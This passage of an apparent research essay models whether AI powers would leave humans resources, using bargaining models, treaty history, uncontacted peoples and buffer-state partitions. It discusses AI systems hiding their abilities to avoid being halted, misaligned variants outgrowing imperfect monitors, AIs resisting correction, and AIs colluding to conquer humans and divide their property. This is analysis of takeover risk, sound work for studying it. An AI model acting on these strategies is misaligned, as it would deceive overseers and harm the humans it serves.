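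If an AI is fully independent, θ is 1 and the condition reduces to 1/m < γ. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need a tenth of them, so they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Powell's model gives the same answer when the AI side is certain to win, because the ceiling on the human share is then d.

A threat that is large today can become small as the AI grows. Suppose humans could destroy 10 units of output. That is 20% of the output of an AI that produces 50 units, but only 1% if it produces 1,000. If AI made resources 10 times as productive in human hands (m = 10), the threat would no longer protect the humans' baseline once output reached 100 units. At 1,000 units, it would protect their baseline only if m were above 100. The result therefore depends on which falls faster as a share of total output, human needs or the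 damage humans can do.

Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests only on threats as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist. The AI would also have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

### Why humans may get less than the AI would pay

The AI's dependence on humans sets the most it would give them, but an AI with enough bargaining power will give much less. Mohseni shows that as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get only what they would have without a deal or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is worth more to them.

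In one of his illustrations, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so humans need a third of them to reach their baseline. A share of 5% would keep them working. If bargaining failed, they would lose half of what they had before AI. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it would leave them only about 13% of the resources, even if it needed their help for everything it produced. They would be half as well off as before AI, by the model's measure, and would accept because refusing would leave them no better off.

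This can happen long before the AI is independent. Mohseni considers a hypothetical path where the AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent, better at bargaining and more dangerous to humans if talks fail. A deal that would leave both sides better off remains possible until the AI could produce two thirds of its maximum output alone. But on this path humans fall below their baseline when the AI could produce only about a third alone, because its bargaining power is already growing. Humans who foresaw this might want to halt the transition in time, which would give a capable AI a reason to hide its abilities.

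He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal good for both sides was possible in 62% of cases even if the AI did not care about humans, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose to try, so they are not probabilities. But they show that, in the model, being useful often fails to protect humans even when such a deal is possible.

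### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them at their baseline. The AI puts weight α on human welfare and the remaining 1 − α on its own goal. Mohseni calls α the AI's alignment. The AI's capability is κ, which means it loses κ units of output for each unit of resources it gives up.

If the AI hands a little more to humans, it loses (1 − α)κ for each unit of resources and gains α times the improvement in human welfare per unit. At the baseline share, the improvement is m/e, where e is about 2.72. An AI with all the bargaining power will stop before humans reach their baseline unless α is at least

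κ / (κ + m/e)

With m at 10, the AI needs an alignment α of about 0.73 if κ is 10, about 0.96 if κ is 100, and about 0.9996 if κ is 10,000. In the last case, it must put some 2,700 times as much weight on human welfare as on its own goal. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units used to measure welfare and output. But if κ grows without limit while m stays fixed, the required α approaches 1 whatever the units.

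In a world of several AI powers, it may not be enough for one of them to care this much. Mohseni considers a population in which AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give some of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster, unless somebody punishes them. Suppose aligned variants give humans 10%. If monitors catch misaligned variants 30% of the time and take half their resources, the average penalty is 15%, which is more than the 10% that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out. At a 15% catch rate, the average penalty is only 7.5%, and the misaligned variants take over.

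Monitoring by AI systems gets weaker as misaligned variants spread among the monitors. If the detection rate starts at 30%, misaligned variants would take over once they made up more than a third of the population. Generous AI powers also have a reason to leave the giving to others, because everyone who cares about humans benefits when someone else supports them. The least generous power then grows fastest, and Mohseni shows that one insufficiently aligned AI with some resources can eventually reduce the human share to the baseline or below.

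### The objection from growth

AI might make the economy so large that humans could live well on a tiny part of it. If so, an AI power would need almost none of its resources to support them, and a little concern for humans might be enough to make it do so.

Mohseni agrees that growth would make humans easy to satisfy, but denies that this gives an indifferent AI any reason to satisfy them. If it neither needs nor fears humans, anything it leaves them is a loss to it, however small. He accepts that growth could help a great deal if the AI cares somewhat about humans. If m rose in step with κ in the formula above, the required alignment would never approach 1. If both started at 10, it would stay at about 0.73.

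His claim that humans would need almost perfectly aligned AI therefore rests on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans just at their baseline. In support, he cites the argument that more resources make almost any open-ended goal easier to achieve. He adds that technology can only partly reduce people's need for land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use up anything.

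The first of these arguments is too weak to establish the premise it is meant to support, because an AI power can always want more and still value each addition less than the last. Suppose every doubling of its resources is worth the same to it. Giving up a tenth then reduces its satisfaction by the same amount whether the total is small or enormous. With m at 10, Mohseni's method gives a required alignment of about 0.23 for such an AI, however large the economy becomes.

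Mohseni's own results depend heavily on the premise that the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. Among the cases in which the AI was very independent, had strong bargaining power and could do humans great harm, the typical required alignment was 0.98 with the premise and 0.51 without it. Without it, none of these cases needed more than 0.9. He concedes that the premise could be false. Even if it is, an AI with no concern for humans would leave them nothing in his model unless they had leverage.

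Humans may want to keep the ability to correct AI systems as well as a comfortable income, and growth would not make that ability easier for an AI to grant. An AI with its own goal has a reason to resist correction, and the better correction works, the more the AI has to lose. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with limited wants has little reason to harm humans who care only about consumption. But if humans would not trade away control for any amount of consumption, he finds that even an AI with limited wants would need to care about them to some degree.

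### Would a tiny share be enough?

If humans received 1% of world income, the upper end of what Barnett has in mind, total income would have to grow a hundredfold for them to have as much as they do now. If they received 0.01%, it would have to grow ten thousandfold. Both are possible if AI leads to very rapid growth, but income can grow much faster than the supply of the physical things people need.

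Land is the clearest example. Bangladesh has about 1,300 people per square kilometre, more than any other large country. If everyone on Earth lived at that density, they would take up about 4% of the world's land, or 6% of its habitable land. These figures leave out most of the land that feeds them. Agriculture now covers about a third of all land and 44% of habitable land, and it would take many years to shrink that area much without growing less food.

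Humans also use nearly all the raw materials the world produces. If their share fell to 1%, production would have to rise a hundredfold for them to keep their present way of life, and more computing or better software would not be enough to achieve that. Even a deal that kept everyone at the pre-AI baseline would leave most of humanity poor, because some 6.5 billion people live on less than $30 a day, roughly the poverty line in rich countries.

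These figures describe present technology, so they do not rule out humans living comfortably on a small share later. AI might produce food with far less land, or AI powers might find most of their resources away from Earth. The period before that is harder, because an AI power that wants to expand has most use for resources early on, when it can invest them to grow faster. Human needs are also largest relative to total resources then.

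Even so, the early loss may be smaller than it looks. If an AI power's resources doubled every year, giving up a tenth of them once would set it back by about eight weeks. A very patient AI power might not mind such a delay. But one that wanted to reach as much of the universe as possible would permanently lose some of it, because the universe is expanding and parts of it are always moving out of reach. If this AI power was indifferent to humans, they would have to threaten it with a longer delay than the one they were asking it to accept. Once AI systems were spread widely enough, humans probably couldn't do this even by using every nuclear weapon on Earth.

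### How treaty terms hardened

A share that is adequate when humans first agree to it can also shrink as they lose leverage. This happened to Native Americans over more than a century of agreements with the United States.

At first the United States had strong reasons to offer Native nations acceptable terms. It had little money and almost no army, and it worried that they might ally with European powers. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that war was too serious to risk for a few settlers on Native land, because it would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. In the model's terms, war would have destroyed a great deal compared with the prize. But the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and the balance of power changed.

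In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how the terms tribes received changed. He asked whether it mattered that in 1871 Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes. This might have changed the terms, since members of Congress answered to different voters, or the terms might have depended mainly on how strong each side was.

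He collected the texts of almost 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and had a computer compare their wording. He found he could place them on a single scale, from less to more harsh, according to how much land and other resources the tribes had to give up. He checked this reading by looking at the words in the treaties. He could then see when the average agreement became more or less harsh.

The reform of 1871 made little difference. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, explains that treaty terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes grew weaker.

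In Anderson and McChesney's count, treaties still far outnumbered battles in that decade, so the terms became much worse for Native Americans while the two sides were mostly making deals. Similarly, a long peace between humans and AI powers would not show that humans were keeping their share.

Spirling's measure shows how harshly a treaty was worded, not what fraction of the land's value the tribe received. The settlers' demand for land was also growing along with their strength, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects. But Wood's finding that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land also suggests that the settlers' growing strength worsened the tribes' terms.

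Spirling concludes that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, institutional details make little difference to the weaker side. His evidence supports a narrower claim, because the 1871 reform changed who spoke for the United States but gave the tribes no new way to make a bad deal costly for it. An institution that gave them such a way might have worked better. In Mohseni's model, a similar institution for humans would count as a cost they can impose, and it would protect them as long as that cost stayed large enough.

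Many tribes also found that an agreement was not final. In 1851 more than a hundred Native nations in California agreed to give up about 66 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land they had expected to keep, without compensation. Ten years later, the Arapaho and Cheyenne signed a treaty that gave the president, with the consent of Congress, full power to change the terms of their earlier treaties. After that, the United States could reduce what it owed them without bargaining.

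## When leaving humans alone is cheaper than taking what they hold

As humans grow weaker, AI powers have less reason to offer them anything. An AI power might still leave humans alone if what they hold isn't worth the trouble of taking. To humans, this neglect can look much like a settlement, since there is no war and they keep some or all of what they had, but the AI power has made no promise and there are no terms to enforce.

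Neglect is in one way more stable than a treaty, because it doesn't depend on a promise. The United States could go back on its treaties with Native Americans as it grew stronger, whereas an AI power that ignores humans has promised them nothing. Humans don't have to trust it or agree among themselves on terms. But they also have no claim on it, so if taking their land became worthwhile, it could start without notice or compensation.

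### The condition for neglect

Let V be the value to an AI power of what humans hold, and C the cost of taking it, including the cost of keeping control afterwards. The machines and energy that go into a conquest could also be doing something else, so let F be the gain that the power would give up elsewhere. It will take what humans hold only if

V > C + F

Suppose V is 3 and C is 2. Conquest would bring a gain of 1. But if the same machines could gain 1.5 by mining asteroids, the full cost of conquest is 3.5, and the power does better to leave humans alone. (C also rises if a war would expose the power to its rivals.)

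The power will leave humans alone only if a deal is unattractive too. Otherwise, it would buy what it wanted. If humans would sell for 2.5, and negotiating and policing the sale would cost another 1, buying would also cost 3.5. The power would then neither attack nor bargain, much as Thompson's AI may ignore humans who produce too little to be worth robbing.

An AI power can apply the same test to each thing that humans hold. It might lose more than it gains by taking everything, but if one copper mine is worth 0.3 and seizing it would bring losses of only 0.1, the power would take the mine and leave the rest. Humans could prevent this if they were willing to fight as hard for one mine as for everything they had, but an AI power might reasonably doubt that they would. Humans could therefore lose their most useful sites one by one, while most people never encountered an AI power.

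### How long neglect can last

Suppose human holdings are worth 1 and taking them costs 2, including the gains the AIs give up elsewhere. Humans are safe for now. If the cost halves every year and the value stays the same, the cost falls to 1 after a year, and after that, taking the holdings is worth more than it costs. If the value also halves every year, the cost stays at twice the value and humans remain safe. If the value falls by only a fifth each year, they are safe for about a year and a half.

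A much larger margin would protect humans for a surprisingly short time. If conquest cost a thousand times what it would bring in, and the cost halved every year while the value stayed the same, humans would be safe for about ten years. Nobody knows how fast the cost would fall, but any steady percentage decline would eventually eliminate the margin unless the value of what humans hold fell at least as fast.

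Better opportunities elsewhere can delay this, but not forever unless they keep improving, because the gain the power gives up depends on how much effort the conquest takes. In the asteroid example, the power gives up 1.5 by diverting machines that cost 2 to use. If better technology let it win with half the machines, it would give up only 0.75. An AI power with the whole solar system to exploit might still attack humans if the attack took little of its time.

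Humans may not notice when their safety ends, since a patient AI power might wait until conquest was cheaper still. Take the first example again, with holdings worth 1 and a cost of 2 that halves every year, and suppose the power values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now. If it attacks after two years, it gains 0.5, which is worth about 0.41 today. If it waits four years, it gains 0.875, which is worth about 0.57 today. Waiting a fifth year would be worth slightly less, so four years is best. For three years after the cost had fallen to the value of the prize, a power that intended to attack would behave just like one that never would. (It would wait less if it feared that a rival might get there first.)

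### Would humans still be worth attacking?

Barnett thinks AI systems would lose interest in harming humans as they came to need humans less. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposes giving AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that they have less reason to deceive humans or rebel. A critic replied that some AI systems would still benefit from harming humans, for instance by secretly releasing a pandemic. In the discussion that followed, Barnett distinguished between the near future and the distant future.

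In the near future, he argued, humans will still control most of the physical world, so an AI that started a pandemic would face retaliation from the survivors. Later, when AI does most of the work, humans will be easier to harm, but harming them will also matter less. He compared humans in that later period to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

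As humans lose influence, they become less able to interfere with an AI power, which weakens one possible motive for attacking them. But the AI power might also want what they own, and a field is just as good a site for solar panels whether or not its owner has any influence. V therefore falls towards the value of those resources rather than towards zero. C is also falling, and Barnett does not show that it will fall more slowly than V.

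The argument also leaves a gap between his two periods. Humans' strength protects them at first, and later their irrelevance does. In between, they could be weak enough to defeat but still strong enough to be a nuisance, which would give an AI power both motives at once.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, argued that AI systems that didn't care about humans could all gain by agreeing to kill them and divide their property. He added that the war would become less risky for the AI systems over time, and that humans would have less and less to offer by staying alive. Barnett replied that even if AI systems extorted things from humans, growth would probably leave humans better off than if AI had never existed, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

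Barnett also considers a less comforting comparison, with wild animals. People often kill animals that are no threat to them, because it takes extra effort to clear a forest or build a road without harming the animals that live there. Barnett expects humans to fare better, partly because they can talk, plan and make agreements. These abilities are a good reason to think a settlement would be possible, but an AI power would have no use for them if it decided that agreements with humans weren't worth making.

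He also suggests that AI systems might adopt a norm against harming less capable agents, since newer systems could one day outclass each of them. He says people protect the elderly partly because they could become old themselves. But no AI system is going to become human, so a norm that protected only outdated AI systems would serve the same purpose. Finally, he suggests that humans could enhance themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. They might then have more to offer, but this wouldn't help anyone who stayed as they were.

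### The comparison with other species

Biology seems to offer some support for the idea that powerful AIs would leave humans alone. Humans could probably wipe out many species of jellyfish, but swimmers find it easier to keep away from them. Most people never think about plankton. Humans ignore or avoid far more weaker species than they set out to destroy. Greater ability doesn't obviously change this, because it makes a nuisance easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy.

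That last point is right when the weaker side is only a nuisance. But if it holds something valuable, the stronger side can avoid the weaker one only by going without that thing. Jellyfish have fared well because people don't want to farm the open sea. Forest animals have fared much worse, although few of the people who cleared the forests had anything against them. A count of species gives both cases equal weight, but which one is the better comparison for humans depends on whether AI powers would want the places where humans live. They probably would at first, because the mines, power stations and factories they would need are already there.

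### Loss without an attack

Mohseni accepts that humans would stay at their pre-AI baseline if an AI could get everything it wants without touching what they have. In his account, the relationship stops benefiting both sides once AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, but humans end up worse off than before AI only if the AI also wants something they have.

AI powers could get what humans hold without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Suppose a family earns 100 and spends 20 of it on food. AI powers buy up farmland for solar panels and data centres, and the price of food rises sixfold. The same food now costs 120, more than the family earns, even though nobody has robbed or threatened anyone. A family that owned farmland might become rich, at least if somebody was still selling food. Each sale would be voluntary, but no agreement would set how much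 humans as a whole should keep.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, expects well-paid human jobs to survive even if AI is better at every task, because he assumes the supply of AI will be limited. But as Mohseni points out, Smith allows for an exception of this kind. If energy can be turned into more computing, starving humans and using the energy for AI could be advantageous. AI industry might also harm humans as a by-product, for example by polluting the places where they live.

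Humans could limit such losses by keeping some land and energy off the market, if they still had governments able to do it. An AI power that wanted those resources would then have to break the law or do without. So even though humans could lose resources through the market, we still need to ask what would happen if an AI power simply took them.

### A little sunlight

Some people conclude from the size of the solar system that very capable AI would have no use for Earth. The best-known reply is that an AI power that didn't care about humans would have no reason to give up even the small amount of sunlight that Earth receives. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a power that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth.

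Humans could try to pay for the light, but once machines did the work better than humans, an AI power would probably gain more by using the light for its own purposes.

If the AI power instead cared about humans a little, it might well leave the gap, since it would give up so little by doing so. But then its concern for humans would save them, and the size of the solar system would have little to do with it, because a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth could keep everyone alive. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of that sunlight.

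The argument works only if at least one AI power wants the rest of the Sun's light. Not every AI would, since some might have goals that a few power stations could satisfy. But companies have a commercial reason to build systems that keep working at hard problems instead of stopping when the result is good enough. Even if the other AI powers were content with what they had, a single one with open-ended goals could surround the Sun unless they stopped it.

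How soon an AI power would want the sunlight that reaches Earth depends on how fast its energy use grows. Humans now use about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. An AI power that began with all the energy humans use and doubled its supply every year would need the Sun's whole output after about 44 years. If its supply doubled every ten years, that would take more than four centuries. For most of that time, it could collect plenty of light without shading Earth, so the sunlight argument is compatible with a long period of neglect, though it is a much better argument against permanent neglect.

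Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth might not be enough. The collectors would have to release the energy they absorbed, and it would leave as heat. If they circled the Sun inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. Earth would then be far too hot for people, unless someone directed the heat elsewhere or built a shield.

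The condition for neglect no longer applies once a power is rebuilding the solar system. It assumes that doing nothing about humans leaves them as they were, but the rebuilding would kill them unless the power deliberately kept them alive.

### Peoples whom states have left alone

Some human societies have lived for generations beside states that could easily conquer them. According to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) by Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, at least 196 uncontacted peoples or groups live in ten countries. About 95% of them are in the Amazon, and 124 are in Brazil. They know that outsiders exist and choose to avoid them, often because earlier contact harmed their people.

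The Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, are perhaps the best-known uncontacted people. Latin America Bureau's *Profit-seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* recounts how they shot and killed an American missionary in 2018 after he repeatedly tried to contact them. They can make a visit dangerous for one person, but they couldn't hold off the Indian armed forces. India forbids outsiders to approach the island, which has little that a government or company would want.

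It is hard to tell from North Sentinel alone whether the law or the lack of a prize does more to protect its people. Great Nicobar, in the same Indian territory, suggests that the prize matters a good deal. Most of the Shompen who live there are also uncontacted, and they haven't become a threat to India, but the Indian government has found a use for their island and plans a huge project there that includes an industrial port. Survival International reports that genocide scholars have warned the project could destroy the Shompen.

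Elsewhere, too, neglect has usually ended because outsiders wanted the land or found it easier to reach. Some 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live in the forests of Halmahera, an Indonesian island where companies are mining nickel. According to Survival International, the companies had known about them for at least a dozen years. Resource extraction threatens 96% of uncontacted groups worldwide. Logging alone threatens nearly 65%, and it makes it easier for other industries to follow. In terms of the condition, one intruder lowers C for the next, so a group can lose its safety even if no one planned to take all its land.

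Lack of influence doesn't seem to have protected these groups the way Barnett's comparison with hunter-gatherers suggests it would. According to PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, critics say governments regard them as politically marginal because they don't vote, while loggers, miners and oil companies want their land. Although others have little reason to attack people with no influence, politicians also have little reason to defend them.

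Some intruders are interested in the people rather than their land. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six uncontacted groups so they can convert them. An AI power might likewise be interested in humans for reasons unrelated to their property, perhaps to study them, and V would have to include that interest.

Much of the harm has also come without a war. Disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon, and Survival International considers mining and ranching at least as likely as guns to cause mass deaths. It estimates that almost half of all uncontacted groups could be wiped out within ten years if nothing changes, though a campaigning organisation's projection should carry less weight than a record of what has already happened. But the survival of 196 uncontacted groups is a poor guide to how long neglect usually lasts, because that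 count leaves out every group whose neglect has already ended.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Uncontacted peoples have allies inside the societies that threaten them. Brazilian government agents guard some of their territories, neighbouring Indigenous peoples report invasions, and international law recognises their right to refuse contact. On Halmahera, a major partner in the mining plans withdrew after Survival International and others campaigned against them. Governments often enforce the laws badly, but some of what looks like neglect is protection by people who care. AI powers might contain nobody who would do the same for humans, in which case the record of uncontacted peoples makes humans' prospects look better than they are.

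Humanity's holdings are also very different from those of most uncontacted peoples, who live in places that states and companies were slow to want because the land was remote or difficult to use. Humanity starts with nearly all the farmland, mines and power stations on Earth. It can defend them far better than a few hundred people can defend a forest, so C would be much higher at first. But V would also be higher, and AI powers would not have to search for these resources, because they would run on human power grids from the beginning.

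Uncontacted peoples can also feed and house themselves without help from the states around them. They tend to do well when outsiders stay away. Most other people depend on electricity, fertiliser and long supply chains, and AI systems might be running all of these by the time AI powers could safely ignore humans. An AI power that lost interest in humans could then do them great harm just by no longer supplying them.

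## How rivalry among AI powers changes the price of conquest

Whether an AI power gains by taking what humans hold depends partly on its rivals. The machines it sends against humans cannot defend it against other powers, so a balance of power can make conquest less worthwhile. But if it holds back, a rival may take everything first, which gives it a reason to attack early.

### Exposure to rivals

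Suppose that human holdings are worth 6 to an AI power and that it would lose 4 in the fighting. With no rivals, it would gain 2 by attacking. If a rival would use the distraction to seize computers or territory worth 4, the attacker would instead lose 2 overall, so it does better to leave humans alone. Exposure to rivals is an opportunity cost of attacking, much like the asteroid mining that the power would give up.

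Rivalry only protects humans this way if the rival is willing to strike. If a war between AI powers would ruin both sides, each may hold back even when the other is busy elsewhere. An AI power that attacked humans alone would then face almost no added danger from its rival, and the attack would be worthwhile again. During the Cold War, the United States fought in Vietnam and the Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan, and neither seems to have worried much that the other would use the chance to invade it. A very stable balance of power might therefore protect humans less than a shaky one.

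### The fear of coming second

In the 1750s, Britain and France both sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley and built forts there. Baliga and Sjöström recount that both governments wanted to claim the land, not to start a war. Local commanders clashed anyway, and neither government felt it could back down. Most people living in the valley were Native Americans, and the land belonged to neither empire.

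AI powers could end up in a similar race for human holdings. Suppose that if one power took them alone, it would become so much stronger that the other would be 5 worse off. A power that attacked first to prevent this would still lose 2 by attacking, as before. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability r, it expects to lose 5r by waiting, so it will attack once r is above 40%. Both powers might reason this way, although each would prefer that neither attacked.

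Baliga and Sjöström call this situation the Hobbesian trap and show how a small chance of meeting an aggressive opponent can set it off. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will attack whatever happens, waiting costs 0.5 on average, so a power that would lose only 0.4 by attacking will attack. If another 15% of possible rivals would attack for the same reason, the risk rises to 25% and waiting costs 1.25, so powers that would lose 1.2 by attacking also attack. The risk can keep climbing until even a power that would lose 2 attacks. Talks can help, but in general the rivals cannot escape the trap without a binding treaty.

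The trap exists only if moving first brings an advantage. If conquering humans took years and everyone could see it happening, a power would lose little by waiting, because it could still claim a share after its rival started. If a rival could seize the main power stations and factories in an afternoon and then defend them, waiting would be much more dangerous.

### Relative gains

Political scientists have argued for decades about how much states mind a rival gaining more than they do. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this concern often stops states from cooperating even when both would benefit. With no government above them, a state cannot be sure that today's partner will stay friendly, so it has to ask what the partner might do later with the larger gain. If a state gains g from a deal and its partner gains w, Grieco's formula makes the deal worth

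g − k(w − g)

to the state, where k measures how much it minds falling behind.

Suppose two AI powers could divide human holdings so that one gains 1.5 and the other 0.5. If k is 1, the deal is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the power with the smaller gain. That power refuses, and humans keep what they have because the powers cannot agree on shares. But the same concern about relative gains makes a race more likely. If one power could take the holdings alone and gain 2, its rival would count this as a loss of 2, even though it lost nothing it owned.

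Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. A third AI power that gains nothing from the division lowers the average gain of the smaller partner's rivals from 1.5 to 0.75. If the smaller partner compares itself with that average, its own gain of 0.5 is only 0.25 behind, so the deal is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to it and it accepts. More AI powers can therefore make it easier for two of them to agree to divide what humans hold. But the third power falls behind both others, so it has a reason to demand a share or disrupt the deal.

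In an exchange published as Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the argument instead of answering it. Snidal replied with another proof that did not depend on the disputed assumptions. An average can still mislead when one rival is much more dangerous than the rest, because the weakness of the others does not make that rival less dangerous.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell asked why states that want only to do well themselves would care about relative gains. In his model, a rival's larger gain matters if the rival can later use it to win a war, so the concern depends on how costly war is. For example, two powers might each hold 50 units, and a deal might raise one power's chance of winning a war for all 100 from 50% to 55%. If war would cost that power 10 units, fighting is worth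 45, less than the 50 it already holds, so it stays at peace. If war would cost it only 3, fighting is worth 52, and the other power was right to worry about the deal.

As war between AI powers becomes more damaging to them, then, they have less reason to race each other for human holdings or to reject an uneven division of them. Grieco thought Powell's model was useful but left out other reasons for caring about an uneven division. AI powers might well have such reasons. For instance, a power with more computing might improve itself faster and stay ahead for good without ever fighting its rival.

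The debate also covers cases such as trade, where both states can become richer, unlike a division of human holdings, where two powers cannot both own the same mine. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes this objection using the 1993 border agreement between China and India. The agreement kept the existing line, which was a loss for India compared with everything it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

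### The partition game

In the first example, a lone attacker ended up 2 worse off. Two powers might do better by attacking together. If they agree beforehand to split the holdings and the losses from fighting equally, each receives 3 and loses 2. Neither exposes itself to the other, so there are no further losses and each comes out 1 ahead. If both hold back, both get 0. The table gives A's result first in each pair.

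| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither power could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, because a power that attacked alone would lose 2. In the other, both attack, because a power that dropped out would give up a gain of 1. Both powers prefer the outcome in which both attack, so the balance protects humans only while the powers fail to agree on a partition.

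Humans therefore benefit from distrust between the powers. A power that thinks its partner will join an attack with probability q expects a payoff of q − 2(1 − q) from attacking, which is positive only if q is more than two thirds. Anything that makes each power more confident that the other will join, such as a shared plan or a record of kept promises, makes a partition more likely.

The balance matters here only because the holdings are worth between 4 and 8. Below 4, even a joint attack would leave the attackers worse off. Above 8, a lone attacker would gain despite its exposure, so humans would be in danger whether or not the powers trusted each other.

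A power might also cheat on the agreement. Suppose it could gain 2 by letting its partner attack humans and then striking the partner's undefended territory, compared with 1 from the partition. Each power would foresee this, so holding back would be the only equilibrium. A partition would then have to be binding, which AI powers may be able to arrange more easily than states can.

With more than two powers, any power strong enough to exploit the attackers' exposure has to join the partition or be willing to stay out. The gain of 2 is also split more ways. Ten powers would get 0.2 each, and the effort of negotiating might easily cancel that out. But having more powers also makes it more likely that one of them is reckless. If each has a 10% chance of attacking regardless of the circumstances, a power with nine rivals faces a 61% chance that at least one of them will attack.

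### What happened to buffer states

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, have often been in the position that humans would occupy between AI powers. Fazal (2004) argued in *State Death in the International System* that this position puts them in danger. Each rival would rather keep the buffer independent than see the other take it, but neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first.

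She tested the argument with event history analysis, which estimates how a state's risk of dying in a given year varies with its circumstances. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on the article, gives the main figures. Her data begin in 1816 and cover 202 states, of which 50 died, 35 of them violently. A buffer is a state between two long-standing rivals that no ocean separates. In any given year, a buffer was about 2.4 times as likely to die violently as a comparable non-buffer, and about 3.1 times as likely to die in any way.

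If a state has a 0.3% chance of dying violently each year, its chance of dying within a century is about 26%. A buffer state, with 2.4 times the annual risk, would have about a 51% chance, so nearly half of buffers would still survive the century.

Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), in *How States Die*, re-examines the risk to buffer states with data that also include groups that control territory without diplomatic recognition. It reports strong support for the claim that being a buffer endangers a state, and none for the alternative explanation that territorial disputes both create the rivalry and kill the state. Buffers also lost more wars, which accounts for part of their higher risk.

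Both scholars found little connection between a state's strength and its survival. That result may not apply to humans facing AI powers, because the gap in strength could be far larger than between most states. Fazal's comparison also differs from the one that matters for humans. She compares states caught between rivals with other states, including great powers and countries with no dangerous neighbour, while the alternative to rival AI powers might be a single AI power with nobody to restrain it. Still, her results make it hard to argue that rivalry between the strong usually keeps the weak safe.

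### Poland and Africa

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland between them in three stages, in 1772, 1793 and 1795. Fazal uses the partitions as a case study, though they happened too early to be in her data. Before the first one, Russia was defeating the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed enough to consider war. Frederick the Great of Prussia favoured a settlement in which all three would take Polish land instead, so that none of them would fall too far behind, and they avoided a war with each other this way.

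Poland tried to save itself with internal reforms and an alliance with Prussia, but Prussia then joined Russia in the partition of 1793. Austria got nothing that time, but two years later it joined the other two and took a share of what was left. Grieco's argument suggests that the uneven division might have turned Austria against them instead.

European governments raced for land in Africa but also agreed on how to divide it. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, in which no African ruler took part, they required any government making a new claim on the African coast to notify the others and establish real authority there. These rules lowered the risk of war between Europeans, but they also rewarded whoever got there first. By 1914, Ethiopia and Liberia were the only African states that Europeans had not taken over.

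Both cases look like the attacking equilibrium in the partition game. The powers stood to gain more from the holdings than they would lose by conquering them together, and they agreed on shares. Ethiopia escaped partly because it made conquest harder by defeating an Italian army in 1896.

### Siam

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. It lost around 40% of its territory to the two empires between 1893 and 1909, according to Hopper's *Why Thailand was never colonized*, but kept its independence and its core. Britain and France settled most of this without asking the Siamese. In *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam*, Jeshurun (1970) used both governments' archives to work out why they left the core alone.

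In 1892, France proposed the Mekong River as the boundary between the British and French spheres of influence. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, was willing to agree because this would stop the French from advancing past the river. The British government in India objected that it would also leave them free to advance up to it. Both were right. When rivals agree to protect part of what a weaker side holds, one of them may conclude that it can take the rest.

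Siam asked for British protection that winter, and Britain refused. In April 1893, the Foreign Office advised the Siamese to give up land east of the Mekong and save the rest. French gunboats reached Bangkok in July, and Britain told its minister there that it would not help defend the city. But when the British thought France was about to take Battambang and Siemreap, two provinces much closer to the capital, they threatened war to keep the French away from Bangkok. Jeshurun concludes that only this threat stopped the French.

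Lord Rosebery, then foreign secretary, had two reasons to want Siam to stay independent. He did not want another great military power on the border of British India, and British merchants had a near-monopoly on Siam's trade, which French tariffs would have destroyed. Britain would have lost both advantages in a partition.

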